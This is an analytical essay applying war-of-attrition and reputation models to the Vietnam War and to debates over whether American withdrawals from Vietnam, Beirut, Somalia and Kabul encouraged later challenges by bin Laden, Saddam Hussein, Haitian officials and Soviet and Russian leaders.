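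Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010), in *War of Attrition*, found behavior even closer to the theory. They recruited nearly 200 people to play companies in a market that was usually too small for two, and collected data on 3,800 contests. In the later rounds, the company with higher costs left first 76 percent of the time, and the median departure came exactly when the theory predicted. Players behaved the same whether they saw the cost of staying as a loss or as earnings they were passing up.

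People do not always yield when in theory they should. Oprea and colleagues cite an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman in which three players waited for one of them to volunteer for a costly task. All three knew one another's costs, and in theory one particular player should have volunteered, but that player did so only 41 percent of the time.

These experiments are better tests of how people weigh the costs of waiting than of how they fight for a reputation. The players were anonymous students with small sums at stake, and no third party was watching to decide whom to challenge next. Hörisch and Kirchkamp kept most pairs together for six rounds, which gave players some reason to look stubborn early. These players did not behave significantly differently from those who got a new opponent every round. This is some evidence against a strong reputational motive in the laboratory, but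 the comparison was designed to detect collusion.

### Where the model misleads

In the basic war of attrition, a side keeps everything or gives up everything, but real governments can withdraw from one town, release some prisoners or reduce their forces. *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (McAfee 2000) models a territorial dispute in which the boundary moves a little at a time and each side chooses how hard to fight. The sides may fight until one is defeated or stop with the territory divided. If they keep fighting, both put in more effort as one of them gets close to losing, whereas in the basic model the last months before a concession look the same as earlier ones.

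Fighting also reveals who is stronger. For this reason, Maynard Smith limited his analysis to displays and excluded contests such as the pushing matches of male deer, which the larger and healthier animal tends to win. In a war, one side can learn from battles that it will eventually lose, and it may then have good reason to quit long before the model predicts. A reputation for resolve is less useful to a government whose army is visibly collapsing.

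Finally, the two sides could often divide the issue itself, as in Fearon's example, but the reputational stake is harder to split because onlookers may care only about who gave way. If a settlement left onlookers unable to tell who had yielded, the reputational stake of 90 could shrink towards zero, and the two governments would have only the original 10 to fight over.

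## Was the Vietnam War prolonged to protect American credibility?

Leaders seldom say how much of their reason for fighting is to protect their country's reputation. Vietnam is an exception, because American officials argued about this in writing for years, and one of them estimated it as a percentage.

Since the mid-1950s the United States had supported the anti-Communist government of South Vietnam against Communist North Vietnam and the southern guerrillas known as the Viet Cong. By early 1965 South Vietnam was close to collapse. President Lyndon Johnson began bombing the North and sent American troops to fight in the South. The United States withdrew under a peace agreement in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

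### What officials wrote in 1965

On 24 March 1965, Assistant Secretary of Defense John McNaughton drafted a plan for Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that weighted American aims in Vietnam by percentage (*Proposed Course of Action re: Vietnam*, 1965, reproduced by Hostos Community College). He gave 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating defeat, which would damage the American "reputation as a guarantor," 20 percent to keeping South Vietnam and its neighbors out of Chinese hands, and 10 percent to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese. He added that helping a friend was not an aim.

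These are one official's rough weights in a first draft, and Johnson may have ranked the aims differently. But McNaughton had already put reputation above the territory itself in an earlier memo, *A Pentagon Official Observes the Situation in South Vietnam*. He thought the damage to the United States' reputation would depend on how it lost the area as well as whether it did.

McNaughton expected efforts inside South Vietnam to fail, and he thought a negotiated exit would probably be humiliating. He still saw a use for fighting because he thought the United States had to come out looking like a "good doctor" who had kept promises, taken risks, "gotten bloodied" and hurt the enemy badly. By this reasoning, the United States could protect its reputation by fighting even if it lost, just as a doctor can lose a patient and still be thought a good one. This helps to explain why officials who doubted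 that they could win recommended fighting anyway.

The same draft lists less demanding ways to limit the damage. Washington could publicize everything that made South Vietnam a uniquely hopeless case, use the next coup in Saigon as an excuse to leave, or start "offensives" elsewhere, including an anti-poverty program. McNaughton also warned that once American troops had arrived, it would be hard to withdraw them without admitting defeat.

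McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, reasoned similarly. HKS Student Policy Review's *On the Anniversary of the Fall of Saigon* (2025) quotes his February 1965 warning that American prestige was directly at risk in Vietnam. In June he advised that "if and when" the United States wished to cut its losses, it should do so because the South Vietnamese had failed to meet their obligations. He was certainly thinking about who would be blamed, but the essay goes too far in treating this conditional advice as proof that he had already given up on winning.

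### Ball's case for leaving

George Ball, the under secretary of state, accepted that credibility mattered but argued that the war would harm it. In *A Compromise Solution For South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) told Johnson on 1 July that heavy casualties would start an almost irreversible process. The United States could not then stop short of its complete objectives without national humiliation, and he thought humiliation was more likely than achieving those objectives, even after "terrible costs." Like McNaughton, Ball believed that sending troops would put more of America's reputation at stake, and he took this as a reason not to send them.

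Ball also proposed a way out of the war in another memo, published by Teaching American History as *Cutting Our Losses in South Viet-nam*. Washington would give Saigon's factions a month to form a government of national union and begin reforms. If they failed, it would say it could not maintain its aid. Ball expected the government either to declare that it would go on alone or to be replaced by people willing to negotiate with the Viet Cong.

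This disguise has the same weakness as the Spartan envoy's suggestion that Pericles turn the tablet to the wall, since anyone who knew how the exit had come about could see through it. But Ball also believed that other governments already regarded Saigon as "a joke" and would think the United States had more than kept its word, so his plan didn't depend on the disguise alone.

The argument reached a critical point on 21 July. In *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, McNamara (1965) had set out three options: withdraw, hold on with about 75,000 troops while the position probably weakened, or expand substantially. He favored expansion. Johnson invited Ball to make the case against expansion, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, a State Department transcript of an aide's record.

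Johnson asked whether other countries would call Uncle Sam "a paper tiger" if the United States withdrew and broke the word of three presidents. Ball replied that it would be a worse blow if the world's mightiest power proved unable to defeat guerrillas. Johnson was worried that a withdrawal would make the United States look irresolute, while Ball was worried that a long war would expose its weakness and poor judgment. Ball said that West Europeans cared about the American troops in Berlin and that the Japanese would prefer a withdrawal to a long war. He conceded that Thailand would be a serious problem and that South Vietnam would come under Hanoi's control.

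Nobody else at the meeting sided with Ball. Bundy said the world, the country and the Vietnamese would all react with alarm if the United States got out. Henry Cabot Lodge, soon to be ambassador in Saigon, compared leaving to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. He also disputed Ball's account of Japan, saying its prime minister fully supported the war. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said he did not know where the Communist world would stop if it found that Americans would not see a commitment through. In a memoir passage excerpted as *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops*, the president wrote that this worry "lay at the heart of our Vietnam policy."

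On 28 July Johnson announced that he was raising American forces to 125,000. He told reporters that if the United States were driven from the field, no nation could ever again have the same confidence in American promises or protection. He had said much the same in a speech at Johns Hopkins University in April. Public statements are weak evidence of motive, since presidents choose arguments that will persuade, but these statements are more believable than most because the private notes contain the same argument.

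The officials did much less to test it. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, found that a working group in late 1964 had rejected withdrawal almost without considering it. Ball got an afternoon's hearing the following July. He went through the likely effects on individual allies, but his opponents answered mostly with general warnings that the damage would be grave.

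### The CIA's estimate of the damage

The CIA studied the likely damage from a defeat in September 1967, when the United States had about half a million troops in Vietnam. Lawrence (2011), in *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam*, describes it as the only detailed official study of defeat between the escalation of 1965 and the end of Johnson's presidency. CIA director Richard Helms sent the 33-page report to Johnson in a sealed envelope, with a note that promised no other official would see it and added, "We are not defeatist out here."

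The analysts, who drew on the views of more than thirty CIA officials, assumed a negotiated compromise rather than a military rout. They thought it would bring the Communists to power in the South, perhaps within a year after the fighting ended, and they expected Laos and Cambodia to fall as well. With some American reassurance, they thought, Indonesia, Malaya, Burma and the Philippines would not fall, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would stay in the American camp. They expected most West European governments to understand that the American stake in Europe was fundamentally different and not to draw "false analogies." They thought the Soviet Union would probably be as cautious as usual.

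The analysts did expect defeat to do some harm, because it would show that the United States could not crush a revolutionary movement that was large, dedicated and well supported. But they judged the risks "more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated."

Two summaries of the study by historians agree on its main conclusion but differ in emphasis. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* mentions dissension at home and "permanent damage" to the American position. Lawrence quotes the analysts' remark that great powers had often absorbed setbacks "without permanent diminution" of their later role. This quotation is better evidence of what the analysts thought than the *Editorial Note*'s one-paragraph summary.

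The analysts thought that fighting affected later challenges (*r* in the chain-store formula) much less than officials had assumed in 1965. They also thought the United States could repair much of the damage in other ways, such as through new aid and commitments. Helms insisted that this was not an argument for ending the war, and Johnson left no clear record of what he thought of their analysis.

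### The search for a breaking point

Another reason for Johnson to continue was that the other side might quit first. American commanders fought a war of attrition in the military sense, assuming that North Vietnam would give up after suffering enough. In *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, Mueller (1980) identifies three ways officials hoped this might happen. The guerrillas might get discouraged and fade away, as guerrillas had in Greece and Malaya. Hanoi might accept a compromise, as the Communists had in Korea. Or the Soviet Union might tire of the expense and press Hanoi to settle.

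American and South Vietnamese forces inflicted terrible losses. The official count of Communist military deaths from 1965 to 1974 was 950,765, which Mueller thinks is far too high. Officers had good reason to inflate their body counts and often included civilians. One study of seventy captured documents concluded that the 1966 count was accurate to within 2 percent, but Pentagon analysts reviewing the same documents found it at least 30 percent too high. Mueller estimates 500,000 to 600,000 deaths. The North Vietnamese commander, Vo Nguyen Giap, agreed in a 1969 interview that he had lost half a million men.

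Mueller then divides the Communists' battle deaths by a population of 20 million, which includes the 16 million people in the North and a guess at how many southerners supported the Communists. By this calculation, they lost 2.5 to 3 percent of their prewar population in battle. Hardly any of the hundreds of participants in a hundred international wars since 1816 had lost as much as 2 percent, and most of those that did were fighting for survival in the world wars. Japan surrendered in 1945 after losing 1.4 percent. The precise rate for the Communists depends on Mueller's guess about southern loyalties, but a lower published estimate of the deaths still gives 2.2 percent.

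Mueller concludes that the Americans made a reasonable mistake, because on the historical record almost any other opponent would have stopped sooner. The political scientist Richard Betts replied in the same journal that Mueller had undervalued what Hanoi was fighting for. The North Vietnamese saw the South as part of their own country, and unification may have been close to an absolute goal for them. The United States lost about 46,500 soldiers in battle. As a share of population, its losses were roughly a hundredth of the Communists', yet it quit first. The war of attrition model predicts this outcome when each side has some doubt about the other's obstinacy, since the side with more at stake usually outlasts the other.

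American officials had no reliable way to tell whether Hanoi was near its breaking point. In mid-1967 the CIA's *Vietnam 1967: A Synthesis of 'The Vietnam Situation'* reported that two years of bombing and setbacks had not shaken Hanoi's determination. Those who believed the strategy was working could always find a sign of progress. After the bombing of Hanoi in December 1972, Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp cited an American prisoner's account of his guards' cheeks turning "ashen" as evidence that the enemy's will had broken. Mueller found no convincing evidence that it ever broke.

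### Four more years

The Tet offensive of early 1968, a wave of Communist attacks across South Vietnam, failed militarily but persuaded many in Washington that the war's toll was too high. Johnson limited the bombing, opened talks and did not run again. By the time Richard Nixon took office in January 1969, more than 30,000 Americans had died. The United States had been tough, taken risks and hurt the enemy very badly, which met McNaughton's "good doctor" standard. If that standard was right, the country had already done enough to protect its credibility.

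Henry Kissinger, who became Nixon's national security adviser, thought the stakes had grown instead. In *Foreign Affairs* that month, he argued that whatever Vietnam had been worth originally, sending 500,000 Americans had settled its importance, because confidence in American promises was now involved. Nixon made the same case in April 1970, when he sent troops into Cambodia and warned against acting like "a pitiful, helpless giant." On this view, each escalation to protect the country's reputation becomes a reason to escalate further.

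In 1969, Nixon publicly offered to withdraw American troops if North Vietnam withdrew its own from the South. Hanoi wanted the Americans to leave unconditionally and demanded a coalition government without Nguyen Van Thieu, South Vietnam's president. Betts (1983), in *Misadventure Revisited*, quotes Kissinger recalling that by August the administration had offered or carried out everything in the antiwar Democrats' peace platform, which their party had rejected a year earlier. Meanwhile, Nixon began bringing troops home and handing the fighting to the South Vietnamese.

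As Betts recounts, Nixon made the crucial concession in May 1971, when he implicitly accepted that North Vietnamese troops could stay in the South after a ceasefire. In October 1972, Hanoi dropped its demand for Thieu's removal. Under the agreement of January 1973, the Americans left and got their prisoners back, the northern troops stayed in the South, and Thieu remained in power. Nixon privately promised Thieu that he would respond with force if the North broke the agreement, but Congress later prohibited American military operations in Indochina.

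More than 20,000 Americans died during those four years, and far more Vietnamese. According to estimates Mueller collects, between 50,000 and 100,000 North Vietnamese soldiers died in the North's 1972 offensive alone. South Vietnam lost some 220,000 soldiers between 1965 and 1974.

Hanoi was insisting on Thieu's removal in 1969, so critics go too far when they say that Nixon could have had the 1973 terms then. But Nixon did not offer to leave the northern troops in place in 1969, so nobody knows how Hanoi would have responded to that offer. The additional fighting secured Thieu's survival in office, which lasted until April 1975.

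### Other reasons to keep fighting

Presidents also had to worry about their political standing at home. Betts thinks Johnson's strategy came above all from his wish to avoid a political attack, whether from the right for "selling out" Vietnam or from the left for going too far. The danger from the right was real, since nearly two-thirds of Americans told pollsters through most of the 1960s that they wanted to continue or intensify the war.

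Interviews with officials give this explanation narrower support. *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War* (Lorell and Kelley, 1985) draws on conversations with thirteen senior policymakers, including McNamara, Rusk and Ball. The officials recalled that Johnson wanted to protect his Great Society domestic reforms and feared that the right would demand a bigger war than he was willing to fight. These motives explain why he escalated slowly more than why he escalated at all. The officials were also speaking seventeen years later, after the war had ruined several of their reputations.

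For Nixon, the domestic explanation centers on the 1972 election. H. R. Haldeman, his chief of staff, wrote in his diary in December 1970 that Kissinger opposed withdrawing all combat troops by the end of 1971 because trouble might follow in 1972, and the administration would have to answer for it in that year's election. On a White House tape from August 1972, Kissinger told Nixon that they needed a formula to hold things together for "a year or two," after which nobody would care. Historians call this the search for a "decent interval" between the American departure and South Vietnam's collapse.

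The tape is strong evidence that the two men doubted Saigon would survive. It is weaker evidence of whether their motives were electoral or reputational, because a decent interval would serve both. If South Vietnam fell two years after the last American left, both voters and foreign governments might blame Saigon. Bundy had wanted to shift the blame in the same way in 1965. Haldeman's entry is better evidence of an electoral motive, because only voters cared whether the trouble came before November 1972.

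Some officials also thought the United States might win. Late in 1965 McNamara privately put the chance of success by early 1967 at fifty-fifty, and McNaughton had given the same odds for 1968. But Johnson's later choices are hard to reconcile with a plan for victory. He sent 55,000 more men after his generals told him in 1967 that the war would go on indefinitely at current troop levels, could last three years with 95,000 more, and could last two years with 195,000 more.

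Another explanation is the domino theory. According to the 1964 version reproduced in Vancouver Island University's *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*, losing South Vietnam would probably bring almost all of Southeast Asia under Communist or other hostile influence and increase the threat to countries from India to Japan.

### How historians divide

Leslie Gelb, who had directed the compilation of the Pentagon Papers, and Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that the system had "worked." They meant that presidents seldom deceived themselves about the odds, agreed with their advisers that South Vietnam had to be saved, and at each point did roughly what was needed to avoid losing it. Johnson's 55,000 men fit this account well. On this view, the fault lay in an almost universal belief about what was at stake, and a different president would probably have acted much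 as Johnson did.

Fredrik Logevall disputes that last point. In *Choosing War* he argues that Johnson had a real opportunity to leave in 1964 and early 1965, when important allies and senior senators doubted the war. The HKS Student Policy Review quotes his description of Johnson as "a bleak skeptic on Vietnam," unsure that the war could be won or that its outcome mattered to Western security. Logevall thinks Johnson and his advisers were protecting the country's credibility, the Democratic Party's and their own. This explains why Johnson was unwilling to lose Vietnam even though he privately doubted that it mattered.

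In *Triumph Forsaken*, Moyar (2006) defends the American commitment, arguing that South Vietnam was a vital US interest and that the 1963 coup against President Ngo Dinh Diem, which Washington had encouraged, threw away large and unappreciated gains. If he is right, the stakes in South Vietnam itself were large enough to justify fighting, with little need to appeal to reputation. Defenders of the war, including Singapore's leader Lee Kuan Yew, have added that it gave the rest of Southeast Asia ten years to grow stronger, which would explain why so few countries fell to Communism in 1975. This argument supports fighting in 1965 better than it supports continuing after 1969, because by then an anti-Communist army controlled Indonesia and most of the region was in much less danger.

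### What happened to the alliances

Ravenal (1975) observed that when Saigon fell, the administration was predicting the worst, while its critics insisted that Vietnam had little to do with the American position elsewhere. The critics were closer to the truth about the major alliances. Lawrence finds that events followed the CIA's forecast almost exactly. Laos and Cambodia fell, NATO survived, and the other American allies in Asia remained loyal.

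The record was worse in Southeast Asia itself. Thailand, which Ball had called the main problem, asked American forces to leave, and nearly all of them had gone by mid-1976. The region's anti-Communist alliance, SEATO, dissolved in 1977. Thailand and the Philippines both opened relations with China within months of Saigon's fall, though Nixon's own visit to Beijing in 1972 had made that easier. The United States kept its bases in the Philippines and its treaty commitment to Thailand. (What adversaries concluded from the defeat is a separate question.)

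Fighting the war also strained the alliances. In May 1971 the leader of the Senate's Democratic majority proposed bringing home half of the 300,000 American troops in Europe. The Senate rejected the proposal by 61 votes to 36, but only after the White House lobbied heavily against it. European governments had more reason to worry about that vote than about who governed Saigon. Betts links support for the withdrawal to disillusionment with the war.

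Leaving in 1965 might still have done harm. Perhaps the allies stayed loyal in 1975 because the United States had fought for so long, as McNaughton would have predicted. But the CIA's analysts expected Europeans to consider how much Europe mattered to the United States, which did not depend on how much longer the Americans fought in Vietnam. Even if allies needed to see some sacrifice, they had seen a great deal by 1968.

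### How much reputation explains

Fear for American credibility probably explains most of the decision to fight in 1965. McNaughton gave it the most weight, and Johnson raised it first when he objected to Ball's plan and later put it at the center of his policy. Officials sincerely feared Chinese expansion, but if they had cared mainly about the territory, they would have had less reason to plan for losing it in a way that preserved America's reputation. Domestic politics also pushed Johnson toward fighting, and part of what he feared at home was being accused of throwing away the country's credibility.

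From 1966 to 1968, the hope that Hanoi would break played a larger part in prolonging the war, because it let officials put off deciding whether protecting the country's reputation was worth the losses. After 1969, concern for reputation explains why Nixon refused simply to leave, but not nearly as well why leaving took four years. By then the United States had shown it was willing to suffer losses and was publicly withdrawing its troops, and halfway through those years Nixon gave up the demand that northern forces leave the South. The election calendar and the wish to keep Thieu in power for a while fit the timing better. Concern for credibility abroad was probably necessary to the whole war and the largest single cause of its first three years, but only one of several causes of its last four.

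## Did leaving Vietnam, Beirut and Somalia invite later attacks?

America's major allies mostly stayed loyal after Saigon fell, but its enemies may have drawn a different lesson. Many American politicians and commentators believe that hostile governments and terrorists learned from the withdrawals from Vietnam, Lebanon and Somalia that the United States withdraws its forces once enough of its soldiers have died. They can quote several of those enemies saying so.

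Osama bin Laden, the Saudi founder of al-Qaeda, is the most famous enemy of the United States to have cited its withdrawals as evidence of weakness. In October 1983 a suicide bomber in Beirut killed 241 American servicemen who were part of a multinational peacekeeping force, and the Marines left Lebanon four months later. In October 1993 eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, the capital of Somalia, and American forces left by the end of the following March. Bin Laden cited both episodes in August 1996, when he called on Muslims to drive American soldiers out of Saudi Arabia. The 9/11 Commission (2004) quotes his taunt that the Americans had left Somalia "carrying disappointment, humiliation, defeat and your dead with you." In a May 1998 interview with John Miller of ABC News, reprinted in the Middle East Forum's *Usama bin Ladin*, he said that Beirut had proved the weakness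 of the American soldier and that his own men in Somalia had found the Americans to be "paper tigers." Ten weeks later al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania.

Saddam Hussein said something similar eight days before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. According to an Iraqi transcript in The New York Times' *Excerpts From Iraqi Document on Meeting with U.S. Envoy* (1990), he told the American ambassador, April Glaspie, that hers was "a society which cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle." About a week after the fighting in Mogadishu, a crowd met an American ship, the USS *Harlan County*, at the docks in Haiti. Deseret News' *Haitians Greet U.S. Troops with Hostility* (1993) reports that one man shouted, "We're going to do to them what they did in Somalia!" The ship turned back the next day.

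A withdrawal invited an attack only if it changed what the attacker expected the United States to do and the attacker would otherwise have held back. Public statements by enemies, like these, are poor evidence of either.

### What a boast can prove

Anyone who wants followers has good reason to call the enemy weak, whatever the enemy does. In December 1992 al-Qaeda bombed two hotels in Yemen, hoping to kill American troops passing through. *Fatwa Issued by Osama Bin Laden* recounts that the bombs killed two tourists and no soldiers, because none were in the hotels. American troops left Yemen for Somalia within days. Bin Laden later claimed the bombing as al-Qaeda's first victory over the United States, even though the troops had moved toward the fighting.

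Suppose we initially think there is a 50 percent chance that past withdrawals influenced an attacker. Suppose also that he would mention them 95 percent of the time if they had influenced him, and 80 percent of the time, as propaganda, if they had not. Hearing him mention them should then raise our estimate of that chance only to 54 percent. Private records are better evidence because leaders have less reason to posture in them.

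The known cases are also a biased sample, a problem that Dafoe and colleagues think affects the whole study of reputation. Enemies who saw the Marines leave Beirut and did nothing gave no interviews about it, so withdrawals look more dangerous than they were. The sample also understates how useful standing firm was, because someone who dropped a plan of attack after seeing the Americans stand firm elsewhere would have had no reason to announce it.

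### What bin Laden expected

American withdrawals did not make Bin Laden an enemy of the United States. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Twenty Years' War* (2016) says his central complaint in 1996 was that American troops were still in Saudi Arabia. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, he had offered to defend the kingdom with his own Arab fighters, but the royal family preferred the American army, which was still there six years later. In the fuller version of the 1998 interview on PBS Frontline's *Hunting Bin Laden*, he gives the troops' presence as a main reason for singling out the United States. The 9/11 Commission dates his calls for attacks on Americans from 1992, the year before the battle in Mogadishu.

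Somalia may still have changed bin Laden's estimate of how hard Americans would fight. He told Miller that his men had stopped seeing the United States as a superpower after the Soviet army lost in Afghanistan. But he said they went to Somalia prepared for a long war, expecting the Americans to be like the Russians, and were surprised by their low morale. This account deserves more weight than a bare insult because it describes a specific change in expectations. But nobody translated bin Laden's answers for Miller during the interview, so Miller could not ask follow-up questions, and it is disputed whether bin Laden's men took part in the Mogadishu battle. Miller later testified that bin Laden had wanted to introduce himself to America, according to a Reuters report carried by UNIAN, *Bin Laden Sought US Fame in TV Interview*.

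Even if bin Laden himself learned nothing from the U.S. withdrawals from Beirut and Mogadishu, they may have helped al-Qaeda recruit other militants. Milestone Documents' *Osama bin Laden* notes that most of these militants cared about overthrowing their own governments and had little interest in a global war on the United States. To win them over, bin Laden had to persuade them that a superpower could lose.

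Bin Laden's private papers suggest that he believed what he said. American commandos took thousands of pages from his house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, when they killed him in 2011. Nelly Lahoud, a scholar of jihadism who studied them, concludes in *Bin Laden's Catastrophic Success* (2021) that he never expected the September 11 attacks to lead to war. He thought Americans would take to the streets, as they had over Vietnam, and demand that their government leave the Muslim world. The papers are much better evidence than his interviews for the claim that earlier American retreats shaped his strategy. But they don't show whether he would have given up on attacking the United States if he had thought it more stubborn, or only chosen different targets.

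The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. If leaving Beirut and Mogadishu made them even 10 percentage points more likely, the expected loss was roughly 300 lives, more than the United States had lost in the two places combined. But staying could also have made an attack more likely. By February 1984 the Lebanese army that the Marines were supporting was breaking up, and staying would have meant fighting several militias in an Arab capital. In Somalia, American forces would have kept hunting the warlord Mohamed Farah Aidid through a crowded city where the United States had almost no interest of its own. Either war would have added to the grievance bin Laden was already using to recruit.

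A slower exit would not have impressed bin Laden much either. The Marines stayed in Beirut for four months after the bombing, but he told Miller that they had run in less than twenty-four hours. President Bill Clinton sent reinforcements to Somalia and kept troops there for nearly six months after the battle, but bin Laden said they fled "after a few blows."

### What Saddam expected

Saddam's remark about 10,000 dead is weaker evidence than it looks. He was arguing that Iraq had kept the Gulf states safe from Iran and that the Americans could not have done so. He based his view on "the geography and nature of American society" and mentioned neither Vietnam nor Lebanon. Iraqi officials supplied the transcript, and the State Department declined to comment on its accuracy.

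Most of what Saddam said that day concerned money. Iraq had come out of its eight-year war with Iran owing $40 billion, and he accused Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates of waging economic war by pushing down the price of oil. Glaspie asked about the troops he was massing in the south, but she also told him that the United States had "no opinion on the Arab-Arab conflicts." Edward Mortimer, writing in the *New York Review of Books* that November, thought Saddam had expected nothing worse than verbal condemnation. WordDisk's *April Glaspie* reproduces a passage in which Mortimer traces that expectation to the meeting with Glaspie, to State Department officials who publicly disavowed any commitment to defend Kuwait, and to the White House's success in blocking sanctions on Iraq. These signals all concerned Kuwait and Iraq in 1990, so if Mortimer is right, Saddam had little need to rely on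 the American withdrawal from Beirut to predict the response.

Saddam gave a different explanation for invading Kuwait to George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned him after his capture. *April Glaspie Meets Saddam Hussein* (PG, 2019) quotes Piro as recalling that an obscene insult to Iraqi women from Kuwait's emir "really sealed it for him." As a captive, Saddam had his own reasons for describing the invasion as a matter of honor, but neither this motive nor the debts had anything to do with American resolve.

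The better evidence concerns Saddam's later behavior. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, quote him as saying that all strong men have an Achilles heel, and that the United States "departed Lebanon immediately when some marines were killed." They do not say when or to whom he said it. In their account, he saw the same weakness when the United States chose not to march on Baghdad in 1991, left Somalia, and was reluctant to risk casualties over Kosovo in 1999. By 2003 he doubted that the United States would accept the losses needed to overthrow him, and he stood firm.

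If so, leaving Lebanon did real harm by helping to make an American threat less believable twenty years later. But the list also includes the 1991 Gulf War, which the United States won. It led half a million troops against Saddam, destroyed much of his army and drove him out of Kuwait, and he still concluded that Americans were afraid of casualties. A few more months of fighting in Beirut seem unlikely to have changed his mind.

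In 2003, American forces captured many recordings and transcripts of Saddam's meetings, but not all of those meetings were private. In the Wilson Center's *Meeting of Saddam Hussein with Delegation of the Jordanian Arab Democratic Youth* (1990), he promises his visitors that Iraq would answer an Israeli atomic bomb with chemical weapons, but he had as much reason to boast to them as to Glaspie.

### The ship that turned back

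Haiti is the clearest sign that one American setback can encourage another challenge. The Haitian army had overthrown the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, in 1991 and had agreed under an embargo to let him return. The USS *Harlan County* was bringing about 200 engineers, medics and other specialists for a United Nations mission to prepare for his return. On 11 October 1993 port officials put another ship in its berth. Police stood by while demonstrators punched and kicked diplomats' cars. According to a memoir excerpted in Far Outliers' *Haiti, 1993* (2005), the demonstrators chanted "Haiti, Somalia!" and the name of Aidid.

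Clinton had announced four days earlier that American troops would leave Somalia. He now ordered the ship away, saying that Haiti's rulers were breaking their agreement and that he would seek new sanctions (Los Angeles Times, 1993). James Dobbins, who soon took charge of coordinating Haiti policy at the State Department, called the retreat "another extreme humiliation" in an interview published by ADST, an oral history archive of American diplomacy. He recalled that the crowd was small and that its organizer, a party leader, turned out to be a CIA agent.

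The demonstrators probably expected the United States to back down because of what had just happened in Mogadishu, and they were right. But that expectation did not last. In September 1994 Clinton sent an invasion force, and Haiti's rulers agreed to let it in peacefully when the 82nd Airborne Division was already halfway there. By then they could see that he was willing to invade, even though he had backed down the previous October.

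The retreat still did harm. Haitians lived through another eleven months of political killings and tightened sanctions, and Dobbins thought the sanctions were a large part of why conditions kept getting worse. Standing firm would have required relatively little. The ship had no combat troops aboard, so landing its engineers that morning might have been reckless, but the ship could have waited offshore for an escort. Unlike in Beirut or Mogadishu, leaving probably did more harm than staying would have.

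The missions in Haiti and Somalia had a lot in common, since both were small, served the United Nations, and took place under the same president in countries that few Americans cared about. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo expect leaders to rely more on a past dispute the more it resembles the present one. In their example, Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned before his country seized the Falkland Islands in 1982 that Britain had chosen to negotiate rather than fight over its former possessions, from Suez in 1956 to Rhodesia. He saw the Falklands as another colony, but the British did not, and they sent a fleet.

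### What Soviet leaders learned from Vietnam

The Soviet Union was the audience that mattered most to Johnson and Nixon. In *Peripheral Visions*, Hopf (1994) used the speeches and articles of Soviet politicians and specialists to examine what Soviet leaders concluded from American victories and defeats in the Third World. If the United States was right to fight for its reputation, those leaders should have seen Americans as irresolute after Soviet gains and resolute after Soviet losses. Hopf studied Soviet gains in Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua, and losses in Ghana, the Middle East and Grenada.

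Hopf found no sign that defeat in Vietnam led Soviet leaders to expect the United States to be less firm in Europe or East Asia, as Washington had feared it would. Jonathan Mercer, quoted in Appel's *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (2013), adds that Soviet leaders were surprised by how much the United States sacrificed in Vietnam, since they thought the country mattered so little to it. Hopf also thinks they learned little from American victories in small wars. He calls the 1983 invasion of Grenada an unnecessary and inferior way to deter Moscow, and considers events in the Middle East, where Egypt changed sides, a much greater success.

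Bin Laden's public statements are a bad source because he had reason to boast about American weakness. Soviet leaders had every reason to do the same but seldom did, which suggests that they did not see the United States as weak. They may have held back to protect détente, the thaw in relations that both governments wanted in the early 1970s, but later evidence makes this less likely. After the Cold War, scholars gained partial access to Soviet archives and interviewed former officials. According to Palgrave's *The Credibility Trap*, they found that Soviet and Chinese leaders had never questioned American resolve and, if anything, had thought American leaders reckless.

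Hopf's finding leaves room for a narrower effect. In 1975 the Soviet Union armed one side in Angola's civil war and helped Cuba send troops, and it later intervened in Ethiopia and Afghanistan. Papp, in *Toward an Estimate of the Soviet Worldview*, records the Soviet claim that a new American "realism" had ruled out intervention in Angola. The Soviets credited this realism to their own growing strength, but Vietnam surely had more to do with it. They also did not need to infer much about American intentions, because newspapers reported that Congress had cut off even secret aid to the Angolan factions the United States favored.

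The war in Vietnam strained NATO and also damaged the forces that were supposed to impress Moscow. According to The Diplomat's *The Real Lesson of the Vietnam War* (2015), the war left every branch of the American military with serious organizational problems and reduced its ability to fight a conventional war. If the Soviets had wanted to act in Europe, they would have had a good opportunity while the United States was fighting in Vietnam to prove its resolve.

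### Kabul and Kyiv

People made the same argument again in August 2021, when the Taliban took Kabul as American forces were leaving Afghanistan. A Chinese state newspaper called this a "heavy blow" to American credibility, as RAND's *Afghanistan Withdrawal Says Little About U.S. Commitments Elsewhere* (2021) reports. Chinese state media also warned Taiwan that in a war its defenses would fall within hours and the United States would not help, according to Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?* (2021). Six months after Kabul fell, Russia invaded Ukraine. By 2024 the former defense secretary Robert Gates was complaining that nobody seemed to be afraid of the United States, which Foreign Affairs' *Credibility Trap* (2024) cites as typical of the mood.

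Days after Kabul fell, Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that being a major American ally had not saved the Afghan government, and that Ukraine's pro-American leaders could expect the same. Vladimir Putin may have hoped that the Ukrainian army would collapse as fast as the Afghan army had, or that quarrels over the withdrawal would keep NATO divided.

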